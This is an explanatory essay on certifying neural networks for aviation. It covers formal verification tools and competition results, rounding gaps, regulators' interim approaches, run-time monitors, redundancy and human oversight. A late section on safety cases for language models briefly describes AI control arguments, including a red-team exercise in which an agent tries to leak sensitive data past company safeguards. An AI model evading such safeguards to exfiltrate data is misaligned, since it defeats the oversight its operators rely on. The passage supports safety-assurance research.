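Stress tests and image-by-image comparisons can only reveal errors on images somebody has collected. Formal verification proves mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The program that searches for the proof needs the layers, the weights and the property, but not the developer's reason for choosing 50 layers, if there was one. Formal proof therefore best supports the sceptics who think certifiers can assess a finished network without a theory of its design. Cheng and colleagues used a method of this kind on their highway networks.

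### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs wouldn't prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so y is at most 2. That limit is correct but too loose to decide the question. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two neurons separately.

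We can do better by splitting the problem into cases by which input is larger. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every pair of inputs, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. If the required limit were 0.9, the inputs 1 and 0 would be a counterexample.

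There is also a proof without cases. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each neuron by its line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, keep track of how each neuron depends on them.

### From two neurons to hundreds

Each ReLU neuron is either on (its total is positive) or off, so each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Ten neurons can produce 1,024 cases. Verification tools try to avoid checking most of them in three main ways.

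In constraint solving, the tool writes the network as a set of equations, adds the negation of the property, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Bound propagation passes intervals or straight-line limits through the network layer by layer, as in the example. It is fast, but the limits usually get looser with each layer and may end up too loose to decide anything.

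A branch-and-bound tool first computes limits for the whole problem. If these don't settle it, the tool splits the problem on one neuron or one input, computes tighter limits for each part, and discards every part where the limits prove the property. It continues until no parts are left or it finds a counterexample. In the example, halving the range of each input gives four squares, and plain interval arithmetic proves a limit of 1 in each. Splitting on inputs works well when there are five of them, but halving the range of each of the three million numbers in a runway image would produce 2 to the power of three million parts.

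Splitting on a neuron is necessary only if the neuron can be both on and off within the stated set of inputs. If the set contains only tiny changes to a single image, most neurons may stay on or stay off throughout. In a larger set, more neurons can switch, and the number of possible cases grows very quickly. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the property as well as the network.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

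Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with at most a few dozen neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks about ten times larger and showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as is the training problem that Blum and Rivest studied.

Reluplex is a constraint solver based on the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for its total input and one for its output. During the search, their values may be temporarily inconsistent, such as a total input of 0 and an output of 0.5, and the solver repairs these pairs one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing its pair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the neurons.

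They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As in PYCASX, neural networks replaced a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, and the 45 networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. Other engineers had already tested a collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out a fault between the tested points.

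One property was that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about 11 minutes per network on average. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took an average of nearly three hours and about 37,000 splits each, compared with roughly 10⁹⁰ possible cases.

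In the most instructive result, Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks to the engineers' requirement that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow. The engineers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn. The proof tool had worked correctly and usefully exposed a mistake in the requirement, but people recognised the mistake only because they understood the collision-avoidance problem well enough to judge the counterexamples.

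### What the tools could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the regular track had 16 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks.

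The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular cases (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly a third of the cases involve very small networks that classify sentences, and without those it settled 91%. The rate also varies greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | What the tool had to decide | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
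|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for collision-avoidance advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence safety | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box containing a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stable output, correct direction of change, output within a range | About 350 seconds on average | 62 of 62 |
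| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | Same class after changes to one pixel or more | 1,200 seconds on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small changes to all pixels | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after changes of one brightness level | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu case, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. Better hardware accounts for some of the speedup, but the methods have also improved.

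The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its cases. Some of those cases allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons probably stay either active or inactive across all the allowed inputs. The benchmark designers removed easy cases from the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets, so the rates in the table don't measure the share of ordinary images a tool could handle.

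Verification tools can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. These counts include faulty or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next-best tool reported 123. No other result confirms the additional proofs, and a mistake would be hard to notice because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample. Two benchmarks include cases with known answers to help catch such errors.

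The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, and its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding agent. An assessor would struggle to review such code line by line. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which the tool writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks it. One tool, Marabou, already does this. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs eventually.

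### What the properties cover

Many of the image benchmarks test local robustness. For a chosen input x̂, the network must satisfy

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x

Any input close enough to the chosen one must give nearly the same output. For the runway detector, an engineer might take one test image and ask for a proof that no change of up to one brightness level in any pixel moves a corner by more than half a pixel.

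A proof of local robustness around an image would rule out some faults that testers could easily miss, but it would apply only to the tiny region around that image. Sun glare changes thousands of pixels by dozens of levels, so an image with glare lies far outside the region around the same view without it. Proofs around all 10,000 test images would leave nearly all possible approach images uncovered. Local robustness also doesn't mean that the answer is correct, because a detector that always put the corners in the middle of the picture would be perfectly robust.

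The five-pixel requirement can't go into a proof tool because nobody can define "runway" as a condition on pixels. More generally, Cordeiro and colleagues write that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but that those inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore usually approximate them by small regions around the images they have. The ACAS Xu networks are easier to specify because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write a rule about an intruder straight ahead as a range for each input.

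Some benchmarks get closer to rules of this kind for images by adding a network that generates the images. In one of them, the added network receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The other network estimates the distance from the image. The verification tool has to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance for all input values in a small range. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, with networks of up to 68 million weights. A similar benchmark concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, and nine tools settled all 60 of its cases.

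The runway developer could try this with a network that draws runways from a given distance, offset and height of the sun. The proof would cover every image that the drawing network can produce in the stated range. Its relevance to real flights would depend on how realistic those images were, which testers would have to check against real photographs.

The ranges can also be extremely small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, an airliner on approach covers about seven metres in a tenth of a second.

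### Between the proof and the aircraft

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. With common 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of the operations, which may differ between two processors running the same network. The standard file format for networks doesn't specify that order.

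Cordeiro and colleagues report two demonstrations that rounding can invalidate a proof about a network. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs that violate a proven property when a computer does the arithmetic, and found some. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden fault that a tool can't detect if it ignores rounding. Both results came from deliberate searching or construction, so they don't measure how often rounding would invalidate a proof by accident. Rounding can also affect the proof tools themselves. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct answer.

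The competition had to change its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the stated limits. If the network's output in the organisers' run fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample didn't count against another tool's proof.

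Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the requirement. If the rounding error in a corner position can't exceed 0.01 pixels, a proven limit of 4.99 pixels is enough for a requirement of five. They would still need a sound limit on the rounding error of the actual flight code. They can also store the weights and do the arithmetic as whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter as long as no total exceeds the largest number the computer can hold. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that this requires different proof methods from those in the leading tools.

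Rounding is only one of the gaps they describe. A network usually sits between other pieces of software. The runway detector's software resizes each camera image before passing it to the network, and the flight computer converts the corners into a position. A proof about the network is useful to the pilot only if engineers also prove that accurate corners lead to an accurate position, and that an accurate position keeps the aircraft on a safe path. Translating between the whole system and the network can also introduce small errors. If a yes/no signal enters the network as 0 or 1, for example, the tool will often check every value in between, and may report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the signal can never take.

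The loss that training reduces can also differ from the property that the proof tool checks. Cordeiro and colleagues report that this can happen even when both are meant to express robustness. They propose that engineers write the property once, in a language that software can translate into both a loss for training and a query for the proof tool. A prototype called Vehicle already does some of this.

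They also criticised the competition's specification language, which had no formal definition and couldn't express a property involving two networks. The organisers have since adopted a new version that fixes both faults, and every benchmark in the regular track now uses it alongside the old one.

### Choosing a design that is easy to prove

A proof doesn't depend on the reasons for a design, but the design strongly affects whether a tool can find one. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers design networks with verification in mind from the start. They recommended smaller networks and piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU, because attempts to verify networks with smoothly curved activation functions had been much less successful. In their first experiments, networks with many narrow layers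 were generally easier to verify than those with a few wide ones, though they gave no figures. They also suggested replacing one large network with several small ones. The ACAS Xu engineers had done this because of their hardware, and it happened to make the proofs easier.

Kuper and colleagues also expected networks with low-precision weights to be easier to verify. The 2026 competition included one test of this, a set of traffic-sign networks whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved the property in any of the other nine. This result does not support the prediction, although the remaining properties may be false and methods designed for such networks might do better.

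Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a neuron's total z always lies between 0 and 1. The neuron is always on, so a tool never has to split on it. A developer could replace it with two neurons, because

z = relu(z − ½) − relu(½ − z) + ½

Adding neurons to a network can make it harder to verify even if its outputs stay identical, because each new neuron can be on or off and the verification tool may have to consider more cases. The program Relusplitter makes changes of this general kind automatically to produce harder benchmarks. The two best tools settled all 120 cases in a benchmark set, while a deliberately simple one settled 52. Accuracy tests can't distinguish the original network from the altered one, so a developer who picks designs by validation score doesn't learn how easy they are to verify.

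### The price in accuracy

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes its properties easier to prove. The most common approach calculates intervals for each training image, as in the two-neuron example, and includes the worst result they allow in the loss. Training then favours weights that give tight intervals. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks with a method of this type. He then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the network is correct and certifiably robust to changes of the stated size.

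| Network | Images | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | CIFAR-10 | 2 brightness levels | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Standard width | TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
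| Wide | TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy considerably. Training the standard network to withstand changes of eight levels instead of two lowered its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 percentage points. Ladner and colleagues give no figure for the same network with ordinary training, so we can't calculate the full loss. But even the worst of the 214 random architectures that Yang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 96.18% on the same images. Yang and colleagues used different networks and a much more elaborate training procedure, so provability doesn't account for all of the difference in accuracy.

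Other benchmark networks show a similar pattern. To make the two vision transformers verifiable, their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one kind of rescaling with another. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For a benchmark on object detection, which is closer to the runway developer's task, the designers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network and used images 52 pixels across, while the runway developer's smallest option is 512.

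The effect of width in Kaulen's table is hard to predict. With changes of two levels, the wider network was slightly more accurate, but its certified accuracy was almost six points lower and the tool left more than twice as many images undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network might therefore be more robust but harder to verify. With changes of eight levels, width made almost no difference.

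A developer who needs proofs can thus justify some design choices. If the developer chose ReLU because the verification tool handles it well, an assessor can check that reason and trace it to the requirement that engineers be able to prove something about the network. But no theory predicts which width or depth will give the best certified accuracy, so developers still choose those by trial. One training run per design may not be enough, since Le and Cao found that certified robustness can vary widely between seeds when accuracy hardly changes. The developer would then have to train each candidate several times and verify every copy.

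## What certifiers accept in place of a design theory

Aviation authorities have begun to approve neural networks, although no applicant can derive an architecture from a requirement. The authorities rely instead on records of the development process, limits on the harm a failure can cause, monitors, backup channels, human oversight and in-service surveillance. Each provides part of the assurance that a known reason for the design would give.

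### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

An airliner's most fuel-efficient altitude changes as its fuel burns off. Collins Aerospace developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an altitude to the pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose an easy case for a first attempt. The function is at level D because it only makes suggestions, and a pilot always decides whether to follow them.

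The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had no rules for neural networks, so it used an Issue Paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant record how they will settle a question that existing rules don't answer. Collins first submitted a white paper that described the network's architecture, its ODD, the datasets and how Collins had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and parameter choices. The paper also included test results to show that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough for its advisory task.

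The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The approved Issue Paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not accept the network's being only one part of a larger program as a reason to relax its assurance requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention the FAA waiving any ordinary requirement or requiring Collins to show why the architecture suited the problem. Collins had to describe its design choices and then demonstrate that the result worked.

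Collins had advantages that the runway developer lacks. The older algorithm can presumably supply a reference answer for any combination of inputs, so engineers can check the network at as many points as they like. Pilots have minutes to consider a suggested altitude, and a poor suggestion will usually just waste fuel. The case is good evidence that a regulator can approve a network without a design theory when the network's errors have minor consequences, but much weaker evidence about a detector that guides a landing.

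### Records of the development process

EASA asks for similar records in more detail, as part of what it calls learning assurance. Learning assurance covers the planned activities that give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs and generalises well enough. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for managing the data, training the network and validating it, which makes the diagram a W.

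Such records help engineers find the cause of an anomaly and let an assessor check that nobody used the test images to choose the design. But they do little to show whether the design suits the problem, because a developer can follow every step correctly and still produce the detector that relies on terrain. Werner and colleagues add that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

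The FAA has doubts about putting so much weight on process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the industry's draft standard for machine learning concentrates on development when it should evaluate the network that ends up on the aircraft. In meetings with companies, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained network, and it expects applicants to set requirements for them and provide evidence:

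- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in the outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

An applicant could establish all six without giving any reason for the architecture. In this respect the FAA agrees with the sceptics who think certifiers should assess the finished network.

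Some documents from outside aviation do address the choice of model. The international specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety generally. The University of York's AMLAS method helps developers build a safety argument for a machine-learning component. The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

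| Document | What it asks about the choice of model |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Select AI technologies, and architectural and development measures, in light of the safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Place the technology in one of three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards, or extra methods added to them, can assure it |
| AMLAS (2021) | Keep a log that explains decisions such as the type of model and its hyperparameters |
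| EU AI Act (2024) | Document the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them |

All four would accept a rationale based on trial, such as the runway developer's reason for choosing 50 layers. TR 5469 is only advisory, but its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

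### Limits on how serious a failure can be

EASA's most direct response to the missing theory is to keep neural networks out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its position that it will initially accept only applications with no machine-learning items at level A or B. Developers must also use offline supervised learning, training the network on examples with known answers before it enters service. A runway detector that needed level A would not qualify, however well it did in tests. The FAA has proceeded case by case, but it also wants to start with low-criticality functions and networks that don't change in service.

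The industry's draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has the same ceiling as EASA. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, developers must still analyse what a failure could do. They can't use the standard if that analysis calls for more than level C. The presentation describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

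Limiting how critical a neural network's function can be reduces the confidence that an applicant needs, though it doesn't justify the design. Testing and experience can make up for the missing justification at level C, where a small fleet can fly enough failure-free hours in a few years, but no realistic amount of either is enough at level A.

The limit depends on engineers classifying the failure correctly. If pilots came to accept every altitude that the Collins network suggested, a bad suggestion could have a worse effect than the engineers assumed when they assigned the function to level D. The limit also excludes some systems that might make flying safer, such as a detector that could guide an aircraft to the runway if the pilot became ill.

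Most of the rules that will replace these interim limits are still drafts. SAE and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot on ED-324 and planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA's NPA 2025-07 has a wider scope, covering both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Issue 03 of the concept paper, the last in EASA's current plan, is also still a proposal.

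In the meantime, EASA handles applications through special conditions, requirements written for a particular novel feature. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but the first seems to have come about half a year late. In October 2025 AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that nobody had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to start with systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

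Anac, the Brazilian aviation authority, approved a system for an Embraer aircraft that monitors conditions during landing and warns the crew if the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. In connection with that approval, Anac (2025) announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, on 29 December 2025. EASA followed in July 2026, approving the system for Embraer's E2 airliners, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). This is probably the first European approval of the kind that Bezzecchi and colleagues had in mind. But AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", so it is unclear whether EASA assessed the system under its guidance for machine learning.

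### Monitors that check the network

Engineers can also surround the network with software that doesn't depend on it. A run-time monitor checks each output, and when an output breaks a rule, the monitor rejects it or switches to a backup. The monitor can be conventional code, so engineers can trace it to requirements and test it to level A. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this arrangement in aircraft and treats the complex function, here the network, as untrusted.

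Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide, and the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and produces images 1,024 pixels wide. From 1,500 metres away, the near end of the runway should appear about 27 pixels wide. If GPS puts the aircraft at that distance and the detector reports a width of 14 pixels, the detector has probably found a taxiway. The monitor can then reject the detector's answer, and an assessor can check the geometry without knowing anything about the network.

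The same check would miss an error that moved all four corners ten pixels to the left. The width would still be correct, but the flight computer would place the aircraft about 17 metres to one side of its true position. A second rule could compare the sideways position with GPS. But if an airline wants the detector mainly for flights when GPS is jammed, that rule could not be used on those flights.

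For the errors a monitor can recognise, engineers can use the monitor to explain why the system should meet its requirement, and they don't have to predict how the network behaves on every untested image. If the detector is wrong on one image in 1,000 and the monitor catches 95% of the errors, only one image in 20,000 produces an undetected error. But the monitor can also raise false alarms. If it rejects one correct answer in 100, there will be about 18 false alarms in an approach of 1,800 images. Engineers could make the system wait for several rejections in a row before acting, though this delays the response to a real error.

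Another kind of monitor raises an alarm if an input image is unlike the training data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, the report by Cima and colleagues, considers both kinds of monitor for a system that spots other aircraft. An input monitor is meant to show where the network stops being reliable, as a known design limit would, but it may misjudge which images are unusual. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs to estimate how likely an image was. The networks rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than new CIFAR-10 photographs. A monitor of this type is also a neural network, so its developer has the same difficulty justifying its design.

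### Two channels and their shared errors

Aircraft designers often guard against failures by installing two or more channels that do the same job. If each of two runway detectors fails on one image in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one image in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of each detector's failures have a cause that affects both. If p is the failure rate of each detector, the rate of joint failure is

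βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is one in 1,000 and β is a tenth, this comes to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so making each detector slightly better on its own would hardly help.

Software engineers learned in the 1980s not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately from the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), they reported 1,255 cases in which at least two versions failed together, far more than expected if failures were independent. Some inputs were hard, and different programmers made mistakes on them.

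Neural networks share errors too, so a second copy trained with a new random seed is a poor backup. The accuracy and disagreement rates that D'Amour and colleagues measured for their copies of ResNet-50 imply that, on average, two copies were both wrong on at least 16.1% of the ImageNet test images, compared with 5.8% if their errors had been independent.

Networks with different architectures still tend to make similar errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that convolutional networks of different designs made very similar errors, though these overlapped with people's errors only slightly more than expected by chance. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that errors became less alike as training methods diverged, and that changing the training objective or the dataset made more difference than changing the architecture.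 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Redundancy reduces how much has to be inferred about untested inputs, since a second channel may work where the first fails. Engineers still need to know which inputs make both channels fail, which a design theory might have told them. They can instead measure how often both fail, but joint failures are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. If both detectors fail on one of 10,000 test images, the true rate could be anything from about three in a million to six in 10,000. The runway developer would do better to pair the detector with something that doesn't use a camera, such as a radio landing beam, which glare from a wet runway doesn't affect.

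### The pilot as a check

Both the Collins function and Embraer's overrun system leave decisions to the crew. The overrun system gives alerts, and the pilots decide what to do, as Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026) reported in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*. A pilot can reject a bad suggestion without knowing why the network made it, so human oversight, like a monitor, makes the network's design less important.

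A pilot can catch the network's errors only with enough time and another source of information. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute takes about 17 seconds to come down from 200 feet. If the runway detector misplaces the runway's corners in cloud at that height, the pilots can't see the runway to notice the mistake, and they have little time to compare instruments. They may also have stopped checking. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that both experts and novices rely too much on automation and that practice alone doesn't prevent it. Pilots may rely even more on a network that is nearly always right.

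EASA similarly warned in its September 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Certifiers will have to do without a human check for the advanced automation in Proposed Issue 03, where there may be no person present.

### Surveillance in service

A large fleet can reveal failures that no affordable test would. Suppose 500 aircraft each make four approaches a day with the runway detector, and the detector fails on one approach in 100,000. Testing on 200 recorded approaches would almost certainly find no failures. The fleet would make 730,000 approaches a year and see about seven failures. The first would occur after 50 days on average.

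Someone has to detect problems that arise in service. No one marks the runway corners on images from ordinary flights, but after each landing engineers can work out from the recorded flight path where the corners should have been. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA expects applicants to provide for recording data to monitor safety and investigate accidents. EASA's September paper also says authorities should ask applicants how they will detect, among other things, worsening performance and changes in the data.

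Surveillance replaces some of the inference from tests with direct observation of the network under the real mix of airports and weather. Testers also learn where the network is weak, but only after it has failed there. That may be a reasonable way to learn about an advisory function, but the first failure of a level A function could be a crash. Every retrained version also has to start a new service record, even under a change control plan.

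### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Large language models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. People use them for so many different tasks that nobody can write down an ODD or a requirement as definite as five pixels. Researchers have proposed that developers instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write safety cases.

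In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer could make for a model's safety, none of which requires a reason for the model's architecture. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and the second is that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. The third is that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved to be credible advisers.

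The argument from inability works much like a limit on criticality. Arthur Goemans and colleagues gave an example for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, designs tasks that represent each of them, and shows that the model can't do the tasks even when testers try hard to make it succeed. If a more capable model can do them, the developer needs a different argument.

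An argument from control treats the model as untrusted, as a run-time monitor does. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), imagine a company that uses a language-model agent internally and has to prevent it from leaking sensitive data. A red team, playing the attacker, makes the agent try to leak the data past the company's safeguards. The developer must then argue that the red team brought out the agent's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The second claim has the same weakness as the runway developer's test results, because it depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

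Companies still make most of these judgements about their own models, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an authority. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A regulator that had to rule on safety cases would probably find the argument from trustworthiness the hardest to assess, because the developer has to show how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly identical scores could behave quite differently in such situations.

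## Does assurance need a theory of design?

Certifiers have approved a few networks without a theory of design, but mostly where an error does limited harm. The case for blaming the missing theory for this limit has three premises:

1. At high criticality, engineers assure a system by giving reasons for its design as well as by testing the finished product.
2. Developers of neural networks lack such reasons.
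3. Tests, proofs and monitors don't make up for the missing reasons at the failure rates that high criticality requires.

If all three hold, nobody can at present assure a neural network for high-criticality use in the way that current aviation standards assume. The conclusion doesn't apply to advisory functions such as the Collins altitude adviser, and it doesn't rule out a new way of assuring networks.

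### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have had a similar argument about machine learning as a whole. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi used the occasion to say that "machine learning has become alchemy". Alchemists made useful discoveries by methods they didn't understand. Rahimi thought such methods were good enough for sharing photographs, but not for healthcare.

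In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists take up a complicated phenomenon only once it has practical importance, and engineers should not be blamed for the missing theory. He also thought Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned working neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

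In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and said that the problem wasn't really one of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts know by intuition. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, also asks for better experiments more than for mathematics, and calls "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". It adds that people adjust architectures until gradient descent can train them, so a better optimiser may give worse results on new data. The runway developer therefore can't justify the architecture and the optimiser separately.

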